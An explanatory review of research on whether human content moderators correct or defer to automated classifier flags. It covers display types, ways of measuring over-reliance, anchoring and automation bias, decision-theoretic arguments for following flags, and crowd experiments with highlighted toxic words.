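# Whether human moderators correct or defer to automated classifier flags

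## What a reviewer sees and how deference is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and videos may stay on an online platform. Large platforms use both software and people to do this. The software is usually a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. Human reviewers, also called moderators, look at some of the content the classifier flags and decide what happens to it. Large platforms have too much content for people to moderate alone. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (Feerst, 2022) puts the daily volume at 500 million tweets on Twitter and over 700,000 hours of video on YouTube. But classifiers make mistakes, and platforms often present human review as the remedy. Reviewers can correct those mistakes only if they notice them, and a reviewer who confirms every flag adds labor costs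 and delay without correcting any.

The share of decisions that reach a person is shrinking. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) described a move towards AI-first enforcement in which people keep the most complex and high-impact decisions. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta had told Axios AI already did half of its content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wants AI to handle more than 90 percent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. If Meta divides the work as it described in March, the posts that still reach a person will mostly be doubtful ones, where independent judgment matters most.

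### From score to decision

Suppose somebody writes, "My uncle says immigrants are parasites. I left the table." Most hate-speech rules would allow this post because it quotes an insult to condemn it. A classifier that reacts to the insult might still give the post a score of 0.8. The score, usually between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the post is to break the rules.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. The second step needs a threshold, a score above which the platform acts. Feerst gives the example of a rule that blocks an image automatically when the model is more than 95 percent confident and otherwise leaves the decision to a human. Under such a rule, the post about the uncle would go to a reviewer instead of being removed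 automatically. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the same split across the industry, with software removing high-confidence cases at once and trained reviewers handling the rest, along with user reports and appeals.

Setting the threshold means choosing which errors to tolerate. A high threshold gives high precision, meaning that most flagged items do break the rule, but it also produces more misses, which are violations that the classifier leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but also lowers precision. Companies change their thresholds for policy reasons. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

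Software also sends each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge and puts the most urgent cases first, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). Reviewers who find a violation mark which policy the post breaks, and their decisions then help train the classifier. If the reviewer wrongly confirms the flag on the uncle's remark, the next version of the classifier may learn from that decision to treat similar posts as hate speech.

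A classifier's output can affect a reviewer before any verdict appears on the screen, by determining which posts are selected for review, their order and which specialist team receives them. It is harder to establish what reviewers then see on the screen. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) mentions individual queues and occasional extra context, such as the different uses of a slur, but does not specify whether reviewers see a score.

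### Six displays

Experiments and working systems differ mainly in how much of the classifier's output they show the reviewer. Six types of display cover most of the range.

1. Queue placement alone. The reviewer sees the post and must decide whether it breaks the rules, with no further mark or comment.

2. A flag. A mark beside the item signals a probable violation. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a Wikipedia tool that puts coloured dots next to recent edits. Yellow stands for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging", so each colour is a score cut into a band.

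3. A score. The reviewer sees the number itself, and can tell a borderline 0.55 from a 0.99 that would look the same under a single flag.

4. Highlighted words. The software marks the passages behind its prediction. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tried one version that marked all the relevant text, another that marked only the most toxic stretch, and a third that picked out toxic keywords regardless of context. Calabrese and colleagues attached a tag to each passage as well: "immigrants" as the target, "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. In the post about the uncle, the highlighting would fall on exactly the words that misled the classifier.

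5. A written reason. This can be a stock paragraph from the rulebook or a sentence about the particular post. *BiasX* (2023) compared four conditions: no explanation, the name of the targeted group, an explanation by experts and an explanation by the language model GPT-3.5.

6. A pre-filled label. The system has already entered a decision, and the reviewer confirms or changes it. Researchers who build datasets call this pre-annotation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested it on 2,784 people, though the task was to check emissions figures from company reports and had nothing to do with moderation.

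Real moderation screens combine verdicts, highlights and stock text. A highlight usually comes with a verdict, and a stock paragraph about hate speech implies a verdict even when no flag appears.

The first display is less neutral than it looks, because a reviewer who knows how posts enter the queue also knows that many of them break a rule. When Calabrese and colleagues tested 25 moderators at Snapchat, even the plainest screen introduced every post as having been "reported as potentially harmful". The researchers made 90 percent of the posts violations to imitate a normal workload, so a moderator who pressed "violation" every time without reading would have scored 90 percent. On the plainest screen, the moderators scored between 73.13 and 92.13 percent.

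Flags on Wikipedia are also informative. In the data of TeBlunthuis and colleagues, editors reverted (undid) about 13 percent of edits with scores near the "maybe damaging" threshold, 45 percent near "likely damaging" and 85 percent near "very likely damaging". Some of those reverts were presumably responses to the flags, but it is reasonable for a patroller to look harder at an edit marked with a red dot. To measure how much the queue itself influences reviewers, a researcher would have to show the same post to some reviewers who believe it came from a random sample.

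### Four outcomes

Once a classifier has given a verdict and a reviewer has decided, there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer follows the classifier | Reviewer rejects the classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | Correct agreement | Under-reliance |
| Classifier is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Agreement is the share of all items on which the reviewer follows the classifier (the left-hand column). An override is any decision that goes against the classifier (the right-hand column), whether or not the reviewer is right. The over-reliance rate is the share of the classifier's wrong decisions that the reviewer follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer rejects. In a queue made up entirely of flagged posts, every classifier error is a wrong flag, because the posts it missed never reach the reviewer. An override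 also differs from a reversal on appeal, which happens after enforcement and only if the affected user complains.

The agreement rate is the easiest of these figures to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts, of which 90 break the rules and 10 do not. One reviewer ignores the flags, reads every post and judges them all correctly, so she agrees with the classifier 90 times and catches all 10 of its mistakes. A second reviewer confirms 82 of the correct flags and 8 of the wrong ones, so he also agrees 90 times but catches only 2 mistakes. Any competent, independent reviewer will often agree with an accurate classifier, so a high agreement rate can occur with or without deference.

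The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has had to deal with this ambiguity in law. Its *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* gives removal above a fixed confidence score, with nobody involved, as an example of a solely automated decision. A decision may still count as solely automated if it has a nominal reviewer. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reproduces the regulator's advice to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Without the second condition, the advice would also apply to the reviewer in the example who made no mistakes.

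### Testing for deference

To test deference, researchers need to know which flags are wrong. Nobody knows this in a live queue, so experimenters plant the errors. Calabrese and colleagues used harmless posts for 10 percent of their sample and paired another 10 percent, which did break the rules, with wrong explanations. Carton and colleagues' classifier put 86 percent of ordinary comments into the correct one of four toxicity bands, but they drew a sample on which it was right only half the time. They did this because, with an accurate model, any display that merely persuades people to agree will raise their accuracy, so higher accuracy could just reflect deference. This makes the experiment less realistic, because participants who meet that many errors may learn to distrust a classifier that would deserve more trust in practice.

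Measuring deference also requires a comparison group that saw no machine output. Suppose reviewers confirm 8 of 10 wrong flags, but reviewers without flags wrongly condemn 7 of the same 10 posts. The flags then account for only one of the eight errors, and the rest come from the posts themselves. In Carton and colleagues' data, participants who saw the model's prediction chose the same band as the model for 53.5 percent of comments. Participants who saw neither a prediction nor highlighting did so 43.2 percent of the time. The display can therefore account for about ten percentage points of the agreement, and the rest would have occurred anyway.

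A comparison group's name should match what its members saw. *ComplLLM* (2026), an experiment in which 232 online participants judged whether conversations were toxic, included a condition with "no additional signal", but people in it still saw a recommendation taken from the ratings of one demographic group. Comparing their judgments with those of people shown a model's verdict measures what the verdict adds to human advice, but doesn't show how people would have judged alone.

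A different design uses each person as their own comparison: the participant decides, sees the machine's advice, and decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It allows a more direct measure, the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions that the user switched to match the system, divided by the number of initial disagreements. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definition on the same restriction. They define reliance as

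Pr[final decision = AI recommendation | AI recommendation ≠ the person's own recommendation].

When a person's initial answer already matches the advice, deference can't be measured, because the person may have followed the advice or simply held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer. A person who started with the wrong answer, received wrong advice and kept that answer counts as over-reliant in the four-outcome table but not under this stricter rule. Two studies can thus report quite different rates of "over-reliance" for the same behaviour. The before-and-after design also differs from the job itself, in which a moderator normally makes one decision with the flag already in view.

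More fundamentally, Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition relies on hindsight. If flags are right nine times in ten and a reviewer cannot tell whether a post is sarcastic, following the flag is sensible, but it will count as over-reliance about one time in ten. They propose separating the loss from following the machine too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. For example, a reviewer who overrides ten flags in a hundred at random, when ten are wrong, has the right override rate but on average catches one wrong flag and rejects nine correct ones.

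None of these measures shows why a person follows a wrong flag. Automation bias (giving a machine's output too much weight) and anchoring (giving the first suggested answer too much weight, whatever its source) would produce the same pattern in the table.

### What counts as wrong

All of this assumes there is a correct answer, which is a big assumption in moderation. Feerst warns against treating a subjectivity problem as an accuracy problem, because people can settle whether a picture shows a dog but will go on disagreeing about hate speech. Company figures have this problem as much as experiments do. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when staff complained in November 2026 about bad automated removals, Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. The meaning of that figure depends a good deal on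 whose answer key was used to count the mistakes. The studies use three kinds of answer key.

Using expert policy labels assumes that the platform's rules give one right answer, which someone who knows the rules can find. Meta takes this approach when it compares new AI systems with its most experienced reviewers. Calabrese and colleagues do too in principle, but crowd workers labelled their dataset, while the moderators they tested were professionals whose decisions platforms treat as the truth. Some of the moderators' "errors" may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

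Correct answers can also be set by crowd vote instead of a rulebook. Carton and colleagues had 54 people rate each comment and then asked other participants to predict the result. This gives a subjective question a definite answer, but the answer depends on the crowd. The classifier was right on 50 percent of the sample when judged against the original ratings, which came from at least ten people per comment, and on 37.5 percent when judged against the new ratings of the same comments.

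The remaining standard is whether somebody later undid the decision. TeBlunthuis and colleagues count a revert as controversial when someone other than the original editor or the reverter undoes it. By that test, about 3 to 4 percent of reverts near each threshold were mistakes. The method needs no labels and works on a live site. However, it catches a mistaken revert only if somebody notices it, and it misses damaging edits that a patroller wrongly left alone, because those were never reverted.

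The three can give very different results for the post about the uncle. A policy expert clears it as condemnation, while a crowd reacting to the insult might well vote it toxic. If a reviewer removes it and the author doesn't appeal, the removal stands and is recorded as correct.

### Who does the reviewing

Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers, who are paid per task online and play the moderator in an experiment. Workers in the study by Carton and colleagues had to live in the United States and have completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 95 percent acceptance rate, but they did not need moderation experience. Professional moderators are employed to review content for a platform, while Wikipedia's patrollers are volunteers who apply their own community's norms.

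Raees and Papangelis found lay participants or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 studies, and many of the tasks had little to do with what those participants knew. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to matter more to crowd workers who have only just learned a policy than to moderators who already know it well. But their moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post, and people who work at that pace all day also have reasons to accept a flag without questioning it.

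## Why a reviewer might follow or resist a flag: theory

Two reviewers can confirm the same wrong flag for different reasons. One skims the post, thinks she sees the insult she expected, and presses "violation". The other reads the whole post and suspects it is harmless, but upholds the flag because the classifier is usually right. The platform records the same decision for both, though closer reading would help only the first reviewer. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce such decisions, but most of their experiments come from medicine and other fields outside moderation.

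### Anchoring and automation bias

In their classic work on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman found that even an irrelevant starting value drew people's judgments towards it (summarised in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). On this account, a reviewer who sees a score of 0.8 on a post starts from "probably hate speech" and adjusts too little. A colleague's note calling the post hateful would also mislead her as much as a classifier's flag.

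Automation bias is over-reliance on machines specifically. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it may occur because people overlook the signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. Research in aviation and monitoring has found that it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

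A moderator who confirms a wrong flag is acting on wrong advice. A reviewer can also err by treating the absence of an alert as reassurance, which *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, calls "AI Omission Trust." A moderator has fewer chances to make this second error because most unflagged posts never reach her, but she can still miss a threat two sentences after the highlighted insult. A Wikipedia patroller who sees marked and unmarked edits side by side can skip the unmarked ones. Experiments can easily leave out this second error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, covers only wrong advice that people followed, because participants had no chance to correct anything before they saw a recommendation.

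To tell anchoring from automation bias, an experimenter could show the same wrong verdict to three groups, telling one that it came from a classifier, another that it came from a colleague and the third that it was drawn at random. A fourth group would see no verdict. A random verdict carries no information, so any effect it has on decisions, compared with the fourth group, must be anchoring. The difference between the classifier and colleague groups is the effect specific to machines.

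Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran the part of this design that compares a machine with a colleague, using 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, with every answer marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, since the student deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers randomly attributed it to a colleague or an AI grader. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers told it came from AI ended up 0.3 points further from the fair grade than those told it came from a colleague, a 22 percent wider gap. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

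The machine label therefore had an effect of its own, but only when the suggested grade was too harsh. A wrong flag is also an error on the harsh side, which is a bad sign for moderation, although grading out of ten is quite different from making a yes-or-no decision about a post. Every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how large the anchoring effect was by itself. The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the statistical analysis points to the AI's perceived ability, yet the teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague.

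Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure both automation bias and anchoring. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate shown. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold and the second moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. For anchoring, they calculated how much each final estimate depended on the expert's first estimate (a weight of 0.55) and on the AI's estimate (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.48 when experts had only ten seconds per image and 0.41 when they had no time limit.

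These figures do not separate the two biases, because both describe movement towards the same advice, once as a count and once as a weight. The researchers also use a single reliance score as a proxy for both biases. No group saw the same estimates attributed to a human. Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI, since an expert who repeats a difficult estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the threshold. A weight of 0.44 is also not obviously a bias, because someone who sensibly averaged two independent and equally good estimates would give the advice a weight of 0.5.

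### Long runs of correct flags

A reviewer who has confirmed forty good flags in a row has reason to expect the next one to be good too, and she may stop checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

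Those effects are very large for people doing a version of their own job. But all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall came from that opening run and how much from the advice itself. A 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

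Rare errors are also hard to spot without machine advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the trials contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. One proposed explanation is that the hand gets used to making the usual response. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect is hard to reduce. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, a study in which clinicians missed cancers at 1 percent prevalence that they found at 50 percent, describes this tendency as probably adaptive in most natural circumstances, because caution about reporting rare events is usually wise.

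In a queue of flagged posts, harmless posts are the rare targets. These experiments used images, and the effect may not be as large for text. If it does carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of wrong flags as the classifier improves and harmless posts become rarer. This would happen even if reviewers couldn't see the classifier's verdict, as long as nearly all the posts broke the rules. A comparison group therefore needs the same mix of posts as the group that sees flags, or the experimenter may attribute an effect of the mix to the flags.

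### Seeing the machine fail

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost more confidence in the algorithm than in the human when both made the same mistake. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the effect appeared in two areas of judgment, and in one of them the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes this aversion to people expecting machines to be perfect, so that they take any error as proof that the system is inadequate but blame a human's error on circumstances.

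In moderation, the theory predicts that a flag on an obviously innocent post, such as a recipe, will make a reviewer reject more of the flags that follow, including correct ones. Nobody tells a reviewer which flags are wrong in a live queue, so only the mistakes she notices herself would have this effect. One reviewer could notice errors and grow suspicious of the flags, while another working through the same queue misses them and grows more trusting.

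Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose between forecasters, which is a different task from ruling on a case. Other researchers have found the opposite preference, with people favoring algorithmic over human judgment, and call it algorithm appreciation. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* lists the user's expertise and the quality of the information provided among the factors that might explain the conflicting findings.

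### When following the flag is the better bet

All of this treats deference as a psychological weakness, but it can also be a sound decision. Suppose that 90 percent of a classifier's flags are right, and that a reviewer reading without help judges 80 percent of posts correctly, whether they are harmless or not. Her errors are independent of the classifier's, and removing a harmless post is exactly as bad as leaving up a violation. Out of 100 flagged posts, she will on average judge them like this:

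| | She reads it as a violation | She reads it as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 90 posts that break the rules | 72 | 18 |
| 10 harmless posts | 2 | 8 |

She reads 26 posts as harmless, and 18 of those break the rules. So when a flagged post looks harmless to her, the chance that it is a violation is 18/26, or about 69 percent, and upholding the flag is more likely to be correct. She is right 90 times if she upholds every flag but only 80 times if she follows her own reading, because she then catches eight wrong flags but releases 18 violations.

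At 70 percent precision, the same calculation gives 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), about 37 percent, and she should override. For a classifier with precision p and a reviewer with accuracy a, the chance that a post she reads as harmless is a violation is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

This equals one half when p = a. She should follow the flag when its precision is above her accuracy, and her own reading when it is below.

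A reviewer who wants only to be right as often as possible will therefore uphold every flag, including the wrong ones, once the classifier's precision exceeds her own accuracy. At 79 percent precision, she follows her own reading and wrongly removes about 4 harmless posts for every 100 flags. If precision improves to 81 percent, she upholds everything and wrongly removes 19, even though overall accuracy has risen by one percentage point.

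To decide well whether to follow a flag, the reviewer also has to know the classifier's precision. If she estimates it from how often she agrees with the flags, every flag she upholds without checking will raise her estimate.

### Costs, blind spots and context

A wrongful removal and a missed violation are seldom equally bad. At 90 percent precision, if a wrongful removal is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed violation (0.18/0.08), our reviewer should override flags on posts that look harmless to her. For terrorist propaganda, a missed violation may be the worse mistake. If it is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal, she should uphold flags she disagrees with even at 70 percent precision.

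Careful reading also takes effort. One flag in ten is wrong at 90 percent precision and only one in a hundred at 99 percent, so a reviewer who earned a bonus for each error she caught would need a much larger bonus at 99 percent to keep reading carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

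The assumption that the reviewer and the classifier make independent errors is probably the weakest part of the example. Sarcasm and quotation can mislead people as well as software, and a classifier that learns from reviewers' past decisions will pick up some of their mistakes. Suppose the reviewer still recognises 80 percent of violations but only 40 percent of wrong flags. At 70 percent precision, the chance that a post she reads as harmless is a violation rises from 37 to 54 percent, so upholding the flag is more likely to be correct. Even if she ignored the flags and followed her own reading, she would catch only 40 percent of the wrong ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes correlated errors as the most dangerous case and argues for measuring the correlation as well as each side's accuracy.

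Extra context can make overriding worthwhile even when the classifier is better on average. The reviewer may know the dialect, or she may open the thread and see that everyone is joking. Her 80 percent could combine 98 percent accuracy on the half of the posts where she has such knowledge with 62 percent on the rest. If the wrong flags are spread evenly across both groups, she can follow her own reading on the posts she understands well and the flag on the others, and be right 94 times in 100. That beats both her own 80 and the classifier's 90. She catches about half of the wrong flags and releases roughly one violation. This works only if she can recognise which posts she understands well.

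A score can help her in a similar way. From a bare flag, she can infer at most the classifier's average precision. If that average is 90 percent, half the flags might be 99 percent precise and the other half 81 percent. If the scores reflect this difference, she can accept the more precise half and spend her time on the rest. If the platform removes the posts in the more precise half automatically, the flags in her queue are 81 percent precise, which is close to her own accuracy. Those posts are probably harder for her too, so her accuracy may fall along with the classifier's.

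An experimenter could test whether reviewers follow flags out of reasonable judgment or bias by keeping the disputed posts the same, varying the precision of the flags around them, and telling participants that precision. Reviewers who weigh the evidence should override flags much more often once precision drops below their own accuracy, while reviewers who are anchored to the flags should change little.

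### How people and machines perform together

On average, a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two alone, which would not happen if people always made these bets well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as moderation does, the latter difference was g = −0.27.

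People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (0.46). One study in the collection found both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's own 73. On bird photographs, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

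The hotel result does not fit the idea that people simply defer to machines. Participants would have scored 73 percent by copying every AI answer, but they scored 69. They must therefore have replaced correct AI answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones, by about four cases in every hundred. In the bird task, corrections outnumbered such mistakes by 17 in a hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis matches the example of the reviewer who knows which posts she understands.

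In the 2024 analysis, displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. But the results varied a great deal between experiments, so some displays could help and others harm, with the effects canceling out in the average.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shortfall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that the problem was fading. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The second estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested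 the AI alone. This time people gained more when the AI gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory. They excluded simple classifiers, so their update applies more directly to moderation by language models than to the older systems behind many flags.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it. If moderators lost skill in the same way, following the flag would become the better choice for more of the items in their queue.

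Professional experience may offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own, although Dratsch's radiologists are a striking exception.

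Experiments since the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 support its view that the effect depends on the setting. The Greek teachers gave extra weight to the AI only when it was too harsh. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study from October, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The researchers contrast this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied mainly on their own judgment.

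## Crowd experiments that show a verdict or highlighted words

Those findings come mostly from clinics and classrooms. For moderation, the cleanest test of showing people a classifier's verdict is still the experiment by Carton and colleagues, because some of their participants saw no machine output. They ran it on Amazon Mechanical Turk in August 2018, using comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles.

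### Guessing what a crowd would say

In the first phase, 54 raters scored each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and the researchers calculated the share who had called it toxic or very toxic. In the second, 480 other workers guessed that share by choosing one of four bands: under 25 percent, 25 to 50, 50 to 75, or over 75. If 20 of the 54 raters had called the remark about the uncle toxic, the share would be 37 percent and the second band would be correct, regardless of the participant's own opinion of the remark.

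Carton and colleagues chose four bands because a harder task leaves people more room to improve, although a yes-or-no question would have been closer to a moderator's job. To test whether highlighting helps people overturn the classifier's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers, they picked equal numbers of comments that the classifier had placed correctly and incorrectly for each band. By the new ratings, the classifier was right on only 37.5 percent of the sample.

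Each participant judged 48 comments for $1.25, plus five cents per correct answer. The instructions to those who saw predictions warned that the model was "not entirely reliable". The six groups of 80 people produced these averages, in percent except for the last column:

| What the group saw | Correct band | Same band as classifier | Band too low | Band too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
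| Comment only | 54.4 | 43.2 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.16 |
| Highlights only | 51.4 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5 | 53.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.87 |
| Prediction, all toxic text highlighted | 52.4 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 9.95 |
| Prediction, worst stretch highlighted | 52.6 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 11.6 | 10.65 |
| Prediction, keywords highlighted | 51.8 | 53.1 | 34.6 | 13.5 | 9.88 |

Carton and colleagues call the "too low" and "too high" figures false negative and false positive rates. In every group the two add up to the share of wrong answers, apart from rounding, so they must include every comment placed in too low or too high a band. They therefore cover more than missed toxic comments and wrong flags. If 80 percent of raters called a comment toxic and a participant answers "50 to 75 percent", her answer counts as a false negative, even though she recognised that most people would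 call the comment toxic.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Agreement with the classifier rose by ten points, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). The researchers designed the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so a small harm or benefit is still possible.

When the classifier was right, people who saw its answer did better than people who didn't, and when it was wrong they did worse, so average accuracy barely changed. The averages in the table also limit how much of the extra agreement could have been with correct predictions. Each extra agreement with a correct prediction is an extra correct answer, yet accuracy fell slightly, so the losses on the classifier's errors must have outweighed the gains on its correct predictions. If the display pulled people only towards the classifier's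 band, at most 4.2 of the 10.3 extra points were agreement with correct predictions and at least 6.1 were agreement with wrong ones. People who moved towards the classifier regardless of whether it was right would have produced about 6.4 points of wrong agreement, since 62.5 percent of the predictions were wrong. Carton and colleagues similarly conclude that their participants were as likely to discard good advice as bad.

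This is over-reliance, but a mild kind. Participants who copied every prediction would have scored 37.5 percent, and those who saw predictions scored 52.5. They were better judges than this classifier, so their own reading was the better bet, and most of the time they seem to have taken it. They also spent 1.7 seconds longer on each comment than people without predictions, which is hard to square with mindless copying. The researchers presume that the time went into reconciling the prediction with their own opinion. (The slowdown was only just significant, and narrowly ceased to be so when they dropped 22 unusually inaccurate participants.)

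Adding highlights to the prediction removed the delay. Participants worked about 16 percent faster than with the prediction alone, but they agreed with the classifier just as often and were no more accurate. Carton and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show no highlights when time is not a concern, because reviewers then have to work through their disagreement with the classifier.

### What highlighted words change

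The highlights had their clearest effect in the group that saw them without a prediction. Placements in too low a band rose from 27.6 to 35.3 percent, and placements in too high a band fell from 17.9 to 13.3 percent. Both changes were significant. It seems odd at first that marking toxic words in red made people more lenient.

The explanation probably lies in the unmarked comments. The classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, which made up about half the sample. The lack of highlighting could have reassured readers that these comments were harmless. Readers of marked comments may also have concentrated on the red text and skipped the rest, which sometimes contained insults the classifier had missed.

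When participants saw both a prediction and highlights, the highlights tended to lower their agreement with toxic predictions and raise it with non-toxic ones. Participants could examine a red phrase and find it unconvincing, but a comment with no highlights gave them nothing to dispute. In a queue made up only of flagged posts, such comments would be rare, so the extra scepticism towards toxic predictions would matter more. There is no sign that this scepticism was directed mainly at predictions that were wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, full highlighting cut placements in too high a band by 2.1 points and raised placements in too low a band by 2.2, and neither change was significant. This looks like a general shift towards leniency, and a reviewer who made it would catch more wrong flags only by releasing more violations.

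The type of highlighting made no detectable difference, and simple keyword marks did as well as those from the neural network. The sample was poorly suited to telling them apart, because so many comments had little to mark under any method. But Carton and colleagues also offer a more basic reason for the failure: finding the offensive words may not be the hard part of the task. Anyone reading the remark about the uncle can see the word "parasites" without help. The reader has to judge who is speaking and what the writer thinks of it, and a red mark on the word doesn't show either.

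In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) asked 114 participants to rate on a seven-point scale whether they agreed that a sentence was racist or misogynistic, then to rate it again while viewing words that influenced the classifier. One group saw the words highlighted in the sentence, another saw a general list of words that the classifier associated with the category, and a third saw both. None of the displays changed the ratings significantly.

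The result agrees with the earlier one but adds only modest evidence. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect (a Cohen's d of 0.84, measured in standard deviations like Hedges' g), so they could easily have missed a moderate one. People who have just given an answer may also want to stick to it. And because the researchers measured only whether ratings changed, we can't tell whether the highlights helped anyone find a mistake. Some of the participants' comments are still informative. One said that the marks mostly confirmed what they already thought, another found the highlighting "strangely unfocused", and a third noted that the AI had missed a racist description. People can evidently notice bad highlights, and the researchers propose using such complaints to correct the classifier.

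### Twelve flagged tweets

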